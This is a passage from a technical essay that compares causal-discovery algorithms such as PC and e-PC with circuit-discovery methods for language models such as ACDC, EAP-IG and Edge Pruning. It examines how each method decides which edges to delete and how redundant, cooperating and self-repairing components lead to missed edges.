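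This matters most when researchers cannot tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator (a variable through which the exposure affects the outcome). They should adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure. In the earlier example, W2 affects A, and the effect of A on Y is 1. If A affected W2 instead, with the same coefficient, A would also affect Y through W2, for a total effect of 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4. An undirected edge between A and W2 leaves both values possible.

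A false removal can cause the same uncertainty, as Zhao (2026) shows in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* Suppose a further variable, V, affects A and has no other direct effects. V is independent of W2 if W2 is a confounder, but associated with it if W2 is a mediator, because V then affects W2 through A. Deleting the edge from V to A therefore removes evidence about the direction of the edge between A and W2.

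Zhao distinguishes between benign and malignant weak edges. The edge between A and W2 is benign here. If its coefficient were 0.05, the two possible effects would be 1 and 1.04, so confusing them would matter little. The edge from V to A is malignant because the possible effects remain 1 and 1.4 however weak the edge is. If that edge may be too weak to detect, a single confidence interval cannot be both reliable and short, even in a large sample, because it has to cover both values. Researchers could instead report two short intervals, one for each possible effect. Because e-PC applies the same tolerance to every edge, it cannot give extra protection to a weak edge that determines the direction of others.

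### Effect estimates from denser graphs

Malinsky tested whether e-PC leads to better effect estimates. He simulated 200 data sets from dense ten-variable graphs and estimated the effect of the fifth variable on the tenth. He gave both algorithms partial information about the order of the variables. Where a graph left some edges undirected, he estimated the effect for each possible way of directing them. The error was zero if the range of these estimates contained the estimate based on the true graph. Otherwise, it was the squared distance from that estimate to the nearer end of the range.

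| Observations | e-PC: average error | e-PC: average width | PC: average error | PC: average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.011 | 0.16 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

PC usually returned a single fully directed graph, often the wrong one, so its estimates looked precise but were inaccurate. Ten times as much data reduced its error by only about a fifth, as we would expect if the error came mainly from bias.

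The comparison favours e-PC, though, because the score doesn't penalise wide ranges. With 500 observations, extending every PC range by 0.076 at each end would have made the average widths equal, and could have reduced PC's error to as little as 0.008, depending on how its misses were distributed. The averages therefore show only that e-PC's ranges were less likely to give false confidence, not that they were better centred.

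Malinsky also applied e-PC to a US health survey to study PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Earlier researchers had examined PFAS and blood sugar in older adults with diabetes, but were unsure whether variables such as kidney function and body mass index were confounders or mediators. Malinsky used data on 3,255 adults aged 65 or over. The exposure was the blood level of one PFAS compound, PFNA, and the outcome was HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The graph had eight variables and so 28 possible edges. Malinsky treated age, sex, marital status and survey wave as background causes of all eight variables.

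With δ set to about 0.035, e-PC removed six edges, mostly ones involving smoking or energy intake. Ordinary PC at the 5% level removed 20 edges and left no route from PFNA to HbA1c, which implies that PFNA has no effect on it. Malinsky considers such a sparse graph implausible.

The e-PC graph did not settle which variables were confounders. Its only directed edges among the eight variables were the arrows into HbA1c, which Malinsky had imposed in advance. He therefore estimated the effect with every adjustment set compatible with the graph and got 16 different values, from 0.0022 to 0.010. Both variables were on a logarithmic scale, so these values mean that doubling PFNA would raise an HbA1c of 6.00% to between 6.01% and 6.04%. Only some of the confidence intervals included zero. With a δ of about 0.044, e-PC removed 12 edges and identified body mass index and blood pressure as causes of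 PFNA levels, but the estimates still ranged from 0.0027 to 0.0089.

Nobody knows the true graph for these data, so the study cannot show which algorithm was closer to it. It does show that PC's estimate of no effect depended on deleting edges for lack of evidence. The e-PC analysis shows more of the uncertainty, but it does not rule out zero effect.

### When some confounders are unmeasured

Theorem 1 assumes that the graph includes every common cause of its variables. Without that assumption, an extra edge can increase bias. *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* explains that when researchers have controlled all confounding, adjusting for a variable that affects only the exposure changes only the precision of the estimate. If some confounding remains, the same adjustment can amplify the bias.

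For example, suppose that an unmeasured variable U affects both A and Y, while W2 affects only A:

$$A = 2\,W_2 + 0.5\,U + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = A + 0.8\,U + \text{noise}$$

The variables on the right other than A are again independent, each with a variance of 1. Ignoring W2 gives a bias of 0.8 × 0.5/5.25, or about 0.08. Adjusting for W2 removes its contribution to the variance of A, which raises the bias to 0.8 × 0.5/1.25 = 0.32. A false edge from W2 to Y would lead the analyst to make this adjustment. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* warns that variables with only a weak link to the outcome can cause the same problem and are hard to distinguish from real confounders.

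FCI, a relative of PC, allows for unmeasured common causes, but a denser graph may then leave the effect unidentified, because the absence of certain edges can be the evidence that rules out a hidden confounder of A and Y. Malinsky still recommends the denser graph, combined with upper and lower bounds on the effect or an analysis of how much hidden confounding would change the result. In the PFAS data, FCI removed the same six edges as e-PC and directed no further edges.

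### Using the same data twice

Even a cautious choice of graph does not make the usual confidence intervals valid. They are calculated as if the graph were known in advance, but the researcher chose it using the same data, so chance patterns that influenced the choice can also influence the estimate. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (2022) calls this "double dipping". One correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of graphs the procedure could have chosen. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible DAGs, so this correction would make the intervals nearly five times as wide.

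Choosing the graph on one part of the data and estimating the effect on the other avoids double dipping but does not help if the chosen graph is wrong. The interval may then be valid for a quantity that is not the true effect, as Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024) note in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*. In their simulations with dense graphs, nominal 95% intervals based on the ordinary PC algorithm contained the true effect less than 65% of the time at every sample size they tried. Even with only two candidate graphs, in a case where the weak edge is benign, Zhao finds that coverage can fall to 89% or lower under one common selection rule and 73% or lower under another.

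Chang and colleagues propose running PC many times, adding random noise to its test statistics each time. They discard any result that is not a valid graph, calculate intervals for the effect from the remaining graphs, and combine those intervals. With suitable settings, the combined intervals contained the true effect about as often as intervals based on the true graph. Coverage tended to be lower with settings that produced sparser graphs, which they attribute to missing edges from confounders.

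They also applied the method to measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells to estimate the effect of one protein, Erk, on another, Akt. Adjusting for all five proteins they placed earlier in the signalling order, instead of just the estimated direct causes of Erk, raised the average standard error by only about 2%.

### Two reasons to learn a graph

Malinsky distinguishes between two research contexts, which he calls causal discovery and submodel selection, and he does not claim that false removals are always the worse error.

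In discovery, researchers want to find a few strong causal relationships among many candidates. A geneticist might search thousands of genes for a few worth testing in the laboratory. Each false inclusion could waste an experiment, while a missed weak relationship may matter little, so Malinsky considers precision more important here.

In submodel selection, researchers know which effect they want to estimate, as in the PFAS study. They start from the complete graph, which assumes no independences, and each deletion adds an assumption that the later estimate may rely on. Malinsky considers recall more important here. He cites a review of graphs in applied health research, most of which were dense but incomplete, and notes that researchers rarely tested the missing edges against data.

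Some studies fit both descriptions or neither. Neuroscientists, for example, may search for unknown connections in one analysis and measure the strength of a particular connection in another. Henckel and colleagues also argue that how we measure a graph's accuracy should depend on what the graph is used for. They accept that a simple count of wrong edges, which penalises extra and missing edges equally, may be suitable when researchers only want to know which variables directly affect which others. Malinsky mentions mechanistic explanation as another use of causal graphs but does not assign it to either context, so his argument applies to circuits only if its premises hold for circuits too.

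## How circuit discovery decides which edges to drop

Circuit discovery also starts from a dense graph and deletes edges, but it rarely uses a statistical test to choose them. Most methods measure or estimate how much each edge affects the model's output, then either delete the edges whose effect falls below a cutoff or keep only a set number of the strongest edges. The methods differ in how they obtain the effect and in whether they keep or delete an edge whose importance is uncertain.

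### Deleting edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) in 2023 to automate a search that researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC needs a set of normal sentences, a matching set of altered ones, and a threshold τ. It compares the full model G with the current circuit H by the KL divergence between their predictions:

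$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_y p_G(y)\,\ln\frac{p_G(y)}{p_H(y)}$$

Here $p_G(y)$ and $p_H(y)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next token y. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly, and its unit is the nat. ACDC averages it over all the sentences and proceeds as follows:

1. Let H be the full graph, and begin at the output node.
2. Take one edge into that node and replace its signal with the signal from the altered sentence.
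3. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Do the same for every other edge into the node, then move to the next node back, until reaching the input.

The rule for deleting an edge from w to v is therefore

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

ACDC keeps an edge only if its measured effect is at least a threshold τ, so it deletes doubtful edges. It also deletes any edge whose removal brings the circuit's output closer to the full model's. On a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

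ACDC tests each edge against the graph that remains at that point, so the order of the tests can change the result, as it can in PC. It also must rerun the model for every edge. CodeLlama-13B, a language model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges at this level of detail, and Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues consider ACDC impractical for models of that size (*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, 2024). Researchers still use it on small models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used it to extract 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

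### How small deletions add up

The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion, but not the total. Let $H_0$ be the full graph and $H_i$ the graph after i deletions. The divergence of $H_0$ is zero, so the divergence after m deletions is the sum of the m increases:

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_i) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{i-1})\Big] < m\tau$$

All the intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving only the first and last. Each increase is below τ, so the total over m deletions is guaranteed only to be below mτ. With τ at 0.0001 and 30,000 deletions, that limit is 3 nats.

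A divergence of 3 nats is large. If we draw next tokens from the full model's predictions, a circuit with that divergence gives them, on a geometric average, about a twentieth of the probability that the full model does. For comparison, *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports two circuits for the task of naming the indirect object. One had a divergence of 0.169 and an accuracy of 95%, and the other had a divergence of 2.447 and an accuracy of zero.

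The limit of mτ is a worst case, since many deletions have almost no effect and some reduce the divergence. Researchers can also measure the divergence of the finished circuit. But τ alone does not guarantee a faithful circuit. Haider and colleagues say that ACDC and similar methods aim to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the loss within a tolerance ε of the full model's. ACDC guarantees only a tolerance of mτ. To guarantee a divergence below 0.15 after 30,000 deletions, τ would have to be 0.000005.

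There is some evidence that the effects of discarded edges add up. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated their circuits with only the edges that ACDC had selected, and also with every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. The second version restored many edges that ACDC had deleted as individually expendable, and its accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher.

### Ranking edges and keeping a fixed number

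Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running the model once per edge by estimating all the effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of replacing an edge's normal signal e with its altered signal e′ as

$$L(e') - L(e) \approx (e' - e)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

where L is the loss or another measure of performance. The last term is the gradient, the rate at which L changes as the signal starts to move away from its normal value. Two forward passes through the model and one backward pass give the scores of every edge. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of sentences, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top k.

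The estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes descriptions of computer code, they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were on average about twice as large as those effects. EAP still matched the circuits found by humans better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

One source of error is that the gradient describes how the loss changes only near the normal signal. Suppose an edge's signal is 2 on the normal sentence and 0 on the altered one. The loss is 0 as long as the signal is at least 1, and rises steadily to 1 as the signal falls from 1 to 0. Ablating the edge raises the loss by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

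Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over m points between the altered input z′ and the normal input z. This is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It puts this average in place of EAP's single gradient, so an edge from u to v gets the score

$$(e' - e)^{\top}\,\frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input when the model's input lies k/m of the way from z′ to z.

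Hanna and colleagues use five points. If the signal in the example changes in proportion to the input, these points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is −1 at the first two and 0 at the others, so its average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in the signal, −2, gives a score of 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect of 1. Averaging over several points also allows KL divergence to be used as the loss. EAP cannot use it because the divergence is at its minimum on the normal input, where all its gradients are zero.

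With either score, a fixed k means that whether an edge survives depends on how many others score higher, and not just on its own effect. If T edges have effects above the tolerance δ, then

$$\text{false inclusions} - \text{false removals} = k - T$$

Suppose a method keeps the k highest-ranked edges and T edges are real. The number of real edges kept equals both k minus the false inclusions and T minus the false removals, so false removals minus false inclusions always equals T − k. If k is 500 and 800 edges are real, even a perfect ranking leads to 300 false removals. If only 200 are real, it leads to 300 false inclusions. For a fixed k, a better ranking reduces both errors by the same number.

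Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges (about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. They also removed components left without any incoming or outgoing edges. On a subject-verb agreement task, this step deleted everything in EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

EAP-IG is still widely used. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that one version of it has the best average results on MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) first uses EAP-IG to cut about 32,000 edges to 3,000, then uses a learned policy to remove more.

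### Choosing the edges together

ACDC and EAP judge each edge separately, although its effect may depend on which others remain. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, chooses all the edges together. It gives the edge from component j to component i a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the normal signal $y_j$ with the altered signal $\tilde{y}_j$:

$$z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j$$

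A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 ablates it. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence between the model G and the circuit C, subject to a sparsity target c:

$$1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \geq c$$

After training, the method keeps edges whose masks are above a cutoff such as 0.5. If an edge barely affects the divergence, the pressure towards sparsity tends to push its mask below the cutoff, and the method drops the edge. An extra penalty during training pushes the circuit towards a target sparsity, but the circuit usually ends up slightly less sparse than the target. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore advise setting the target above 100%, which no circuit can reach, so that the penalty keeps favouring sparser circuits.

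On the naming task with varied sentence templates, Edge Pruning matched the faithfulness of the next-best method with 2.65 times fewer edges. In CodeLlama-13B, it found circuits that matched the full model's accuracy at evaluating logical expressions while using less than 0.04% of the edges, or about 1,550.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines Edge Pruning with EAP, a faster method. It first applies EAP with a very low cutoff, to keep edges that look weak alone but matter in combination, and then runs Edge Pruning on the edges that remain. This took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone, and gave similar faithfulness. The first stage accepts many false inclusions to avoid false removals, but the second still prunes the circuit to about 94% sparsity.

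Haider and colleagues apply masks to components instead of edges, from whole layers down to single neurons. Their loss combines a measure of fit with a penalty on the number of components, and a weight λ sets the balance. On the naming task, their method removed half of the MLP layers, while Edge Pruning removed none. Accuracy was about the same, but KL divergence was 0.466 for their method and 0.169 for Edge Pruning. Whether their circuit is better depends on how much fit a researcher would give up for a simpler explanation, and the choice of λ sets that trade-off in advance.

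### Pruning graphs of features

Attention heads and MLP layers often play many unrelated roles. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLP layers with a separately trained network whose units, called features, are mostly inactive and often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, in which each edge is one feature's linear contribution to another feature or to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph in four steps:

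1. Take the absolute value of every edge, then rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Add up influence along routes of every length: $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$.
3. Rank the nodes by their total influence on the likely output tokens, and keep the top ones up to about 80% of the total.
4. Score each remaining edge by its share of its target's input, multiplied by the target's influence. Keep the top edges up to about 98% of the total score.

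Suppose the output gets 70% of its direct input from feature A and 30% from feature B. A gets 75% of its input from D and 25% from C, while B gets all of its input from D. Summed over all routes, the influences on the output are 0.825 for D, 0.70 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.175 for C. D and A account for 76% of the total, and adding B would bring it to 91%. An 80% limit therefore keeps only D and A and drops B, which supplies 30% of the output's direct input.

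Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative influences from cancelling out in the ranking. The influence scores also predict the effects of ablation reasonably well. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on later features and the measured effect of ablating it was 0.72.

The pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds, 0.8 and 0.98, "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret. An open-source tool for making such graphs uses the same values by default, according to PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*.

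### Regression without ablation

CircuitLasso, a method from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, is closer to causal discovery because it doesn't ablate anything. It records the activity X of many components over many inputs and predicts each component from earlier ones with a linear formula. It chooses the coefficients A by minimising

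$$\|X - A^{\top}X\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. This penalised regression, the Lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. An edge exists wherever a coefficient is not zero.

If the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, and the error term has a factor of ½, the penalty turns an ordinary regression estimate $\hat{a}$ into

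$$\text{sign}(\hat{a})\,\max(|\hat{a}| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

With the penalty λ set to 0.1, an estimate of 0.30 becomes 0.20 and the edge stays, while an estimate of 0.08 becomes zero and the edge is dropped. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty removes weak dependencies whether they are artefacts or "genuine but small effects". But CircuitLasso is faster than EAP-IG, averaging 16 seconds against 49 on 17 test cases, with similar overall accuracy.

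### How this differs from PC

Yin and colleagues compare ACDC's repeated deletions to those of the PC algorithm, but the two work under very different conditions:

| | PC | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | Unknown | Known from the model's design |
| Direction of edges | Partly inferred from missing edges | Fixed by the order of computation |
| Evidence | Associations in observational data | Usually ablations, or estimates of their effects |
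| More data | Often expensive or impossible to get | Usually cheap to generate |
| Tests of each edge | Up to one per conditioning set | One in ACDC |
| Reason to delete | A test fails to reject independence | Small effect, or no room in the budget |

In causal discovery, falsely including an edge can leave other edges undirected. This problem does not arise in a neural network. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so the direction of every edge is known no matter how many edges stay in the graph.

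Ablation also removes the problem of confounding, because the researcher sets the signal directly. But one ablation shows an edge's effect in only one situation. Zhang and Spirtes count an edge as real if it has an effect under at least one setting of the other variables. ACDC tests each edge on the sentences in the data set, with all previously deleted edges ablated, so an edge that has no effect in that test may still have one under other conditions.

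A given model always produces the same activity for the same sentence, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of sentences. Sentences are easy to obtain, so this error should be easy to reduce, but researchers do not always use many. Khadka uses 20 pairs per behaviour, and Bhaskar and colleagues mostly train on 150 or 200 examples, though they also test a set of 100,000. Suppose an edge's effect on the divergence varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. With 20 sentences, the standard error of the average is about 0.0022, which is 22 times a τ of 0.0001. Reducing it to half of τ would take 40,000 sentences.

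ACDC makes no allowance for this error in the average. If the true effect of an edge is exactly τ, the average falls below τ about half the time, and ACDC then deletes the edge. An equivalence test at the 5% level with tolerance τ would delete it at most about 5% of the time. ACDC's rule is therefore similar to Malinsky's e-PC without the safety margin.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times under each condition and found that it chose different edges from run to run, even though the resulting circuits worked about equally well. They suggest keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This makes the result more stable but also deletes any edge that appears in only one of the three runs.

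### What counts as a real edge

In causal discovery, an edge is either in the true graph or not, even if nobody can tell which. In a trained language model, almost every edge has some effect, though Hanna and colleagues describe most edges as "near irrelevant" to a circuit.

The clearest exceptions are small transformers that researchers compile from a known program. In two such models, ACDC recovered the true circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero when it ablated edges by replacing their signals with zeros. This suggests that the unneeded edges had no effect. ACDC did poorly on the same models when it used signals from altered inputs instead.

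For ordinary language models, researchers often treat a circuit that people found by hand, such as the 1,041-edge circuit for the naming task, as the correct answer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones. An apparent false inclusion may therefore be a real edge that people missed.

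The alternative is to call an edge real if its effect exceeds a threshold δ, but the size of the effect depends on which part of the output we measure. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. An edge that affects only unlikely tokens is then needed to explain the full distribution but not the top prediction.

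There may also be no single true circuit. If two circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well and an edge appears in only one of them, we can't clearly call its presence a false inclusion or its absence a false removal. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that discovery methods may sample from a set of interchangeable circuits instead of recovering a unique mechanism.

### Cutoffs without error costs

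Suppose that a researcher could say how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an edge is real, $C_R$ the cost of a false removal and $C_I$ the cost of a false inclusion. Deleting the edge has an expected cost of $p\,C_R$, and keeping it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_I$. Deletion is therefore the better choice only if

$$p < \frac{C_I}{C_I + C_R}$$

If a false removal is four times as bad as a false inclusion, the researcher should delete an edge only when it has less than a 20% chance of being real. That threshold rises to 80% if a false inclusion is four times as bad as a false removal.

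None of the methods above estimates p or requires the researcher to specify how bad each of the two errors is. ACDC's τ is an amount of divergence, EAP's k is a number of edges, and the penalties in Edge Pruning and CircuitLasso trade the number of edges against fit. Each setting implies some preference between false removal and false inclusion, but the researcher does not have to state or defend it.

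Khadka makes the trade-off unusually explicit. The policy in *MechRL* earns rewards for increasing

$$w\Big(1 - \frac{k}{K}\Big) - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

where k is the number of edges left out of K = 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness, and τ is now a target for faithfulness. As long as f stays above the target, cutting any edge earns a reward, even if faithfulness falls. Below the target, a cut pays only if the loss of faithfulness is less than w/(λK). If λ were ten times w, that would be 1/30,000 per edge. This is still a price for edges in general and not for errors, because the formula charges as much for keeping a real edge as for keeping a false one.

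Yin and colleagues write that spurious edges are generally more problematic in practice than missing ones, but they do not argue for this or give a ratio. They call their sparse graph "conservative" because it contains only the strongest dependencies. Malinsky, by contrast, calls his method "cautious" because it tends not to delete edges.

Each of these methods has a setting that can make the circuit denser (a lower τ, a larger k or a weaker penalty), and that setting can determine whether a whole type of component appears. For example, the naming circuit includes attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. In the original ACDC experiments, runs using the logit difference missed these heads altogether, and runs using KL divergence recovered them only at very small thresholds.

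## Redundant, cooperating and cancelling parts: when a causal edge shows no effect

Most circuit-discovery methods delete an edge if they measure or estimate that ablating it barely changes the output. But a single ablation tests the edge under only one setting of the other signals, often the one in which every other component works normally. The edge may have an effect under another setting, so deleting it can be a false removal even if the measured effect is exactly right.

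### Signals that can replace each other

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate: OR, AND and additive. They build each gate in a toy transformer in which two attention heads, A1 and A2, send signals to a component B. Each head sends 1 when active and 0 when ablated, except that A2 sends 1.5 in the additive gate. With x as the sum of the two signals, B behaves as follows:

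| Gate | Formula for B | Neither head active | One head active | Both heads active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both edges in the OR gate are real, but ablating either head alone leaves B at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. ACDC tests edges one at a time and makes each deletion permanent, so it deletes whichever edge it tests first. B then depends entirely on the other edge, so ACDC keeps that one. The resulting circuit reproduces B perfectly but is missing one of the gate's two edges, and testing them in the opposite order would remove the other edge instead.

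Edge Pruning also keeps one of the two edges, and the starting values of its masks determine which. EAP finds neither, because it estimates each effect with the other edge intact. When x is 2, a small change in either signal does not change B, so both gradients are zero.

EAP-IG can do better here because it also takes gradients at weaker signals, where B still responds. If both signals grow in proportion as the input moves from the altered sentence to the normal one, B has a slope of 1 at two of the five points and 0 at the rest, so each edge scores 0.4, even though ablating either one alone changes nothing.

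### Signals that work together

An AND gate causes the opposite problem. Noising, which starts from the normal run and removes signals, finds both edges because B falls to 0 when either signal is missing. Denoising starts from the altered run, in which neither head is active, and restores signals. Restoring A1 alone leaves B at 0, so a greedy search excludes A1's edge from the circuit and leaves its signal restored. Restoring A2 then raises B to 1, so the search includes only A2's edge.

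Denoising finds both edges of the OR gate, since restoring either signal raises B from 0 to 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes the same contrast between AND and OR gates. In an additive gate, each signal contributes separately, so both noising and denoising find both edges.

Heads in real models can also matter more as a group than their individual scores suggest. In the circuit for naming the indirect object, four heads turn attention away from the repeated name. Gu and colleagues found that EAP gave these heads low scores and failed to recover all of them at about 94% sparsity, while their hybrid method kept all four.

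Even exact measurements of each connection's individual effect may not identify a working circuit. *FlyHack* (2026) ablated every connection individually in ten models of a fly's visual system, then kept the highest-ranked connections and set the rest to zero. Even with connections ranked by their true effects, reproducing most of a model's responses to moving patterns took a median of 320 of the 604 connections.

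### Influences that cancel

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two small equations to show how a component can matter without its ablation changing the output. Let a component X have the value u on a given input, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

where f is the contribution of a second component, F. Under erasure, F always outputs −x. Under self-repair, F outputs 0 while X works normally, but outputs u if anything changes X. With u = 2, ablating X leaves the output unchanged in both cases:

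| | Normal run | X ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Self-repair | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Ablating single edges reveals more than ablating the whole component. If we remove only the signal from X to the output, while F still receives X's normal value, y falls by 2 in both cases. But some edges still show no effect. Suppose that, in the erasure case, X gets its value from an earlier component E. Ablating the edge from E to X removes both the signal and its cancellation, so y stays at 0. Denoising that edge also shows no effect, because it restores both.

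In the self-repair case, the hidden edge runs from F to the output. F contributes nothing in the normal run, so noising removes nothing and denoising restores nothing. Combining noising and denoising solves the problem for OR gates, but not for a backup that is inactive until another component fails.

Because of cancellation, A can affect B and B can affect C without A having an overall effect on C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller argues that this will often happen in neural networks, because there are usually many routes between two components.

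A circuit built only from effects on the output can therefore leave out how its own parts work. In Mueller's example, a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a small language model, included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges into that feature. Mueller reran the discovery method using the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new graph, layer-0 features for particular numbers fed layer-1 features for sequences of numbers, which fed layer-2 features for increasing sequences.

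The new graph also included features for numbers in citations, which may reflect the particular texts in the data set more than the general behaviour. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local influences, but warns that keeping all of them would make the graph too large to interpret.

### Searching in both directions

Chen and colleagues run each discovery method in both directions, noising and denoising, and combine the results to find all three kinds of gate. For ACDC, they sum the increases in KL divergence from noising and from denoising an edge, and compare the total with the threshold τ. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates. For Edge Pruning, they train the masks separately in each direction and average them.

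They also use the two searches to label edges. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds to an OR gate, and one that both find to an additive gate. This works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit were much larger, for example, it would contain additive edges that the denoising circuit lacked, and the method would mislabel them as AND edges.

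To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same component. In the AND group, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. In the OR group, removing one edge had little effect. In the additive group, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

They then compared the combined method with noising alone in GPT-2 small, using ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. The three tasks were naming the indirect object, completing a date with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject. For each task, they compared circuits of 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 edges.

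To measure completeness, they removed each circuit from the model and tested what was left. Removing a circuit found by the combined method did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising, which suggests that removing the combined method's circuit left fewer working alternatives. The difference was largest for EAP, as we would expect, because EAP finds neither edge of an OR gate.

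The circuits also varied less from run to run. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For 1,000-edge circuits on the naming task, the combined method lowered the average count by about 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for Edge Pruning. These reductions are fairly small, since two such circuits could disagree on as many as 2,000 edges. EAP's circuits varied least, but this does not show that they were complete, because a method that misses both edges of an OR gate every time also gives consistent results for that gate.

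Circuit faithfulness barely improved, except with EAP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. The toy gates explain the result, because a faithful circuit needs every edge of each AND gate and additive gate but only one edge of each OR gate. Adding the other OR edges makes the circuit more complete but brings its output no closer to the model's, so leaving them out does not lower the faithfulness score.

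### Backup heads in language models

Wang and colleagues discovered backups by accident. In their naming circuit, three heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. To check for further copies of these heads, they ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the task. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like the name movers even without the ablation, while the others attend to the names in different ways.

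Mueller identifies this as preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and also stops a second cause from producing it. A researcher can find the backup by ablating the first cause and then searching again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on the same task. It ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers, first by the effect of ablating each one in the intact model, and then by how much removing the name movers increased that effect. A known backup had a 60% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head in the first ranking and a 94% chance in the second, compared with 50% by chance.

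Including the eight backups did not make Wang and colleagues' circuit complete. Their test of completeness removes the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares the resulting logit differences:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

For a complete circuit, this gap is small for every K. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they chose heads for K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that removing the same heads can affect the circuit and the model very differently.

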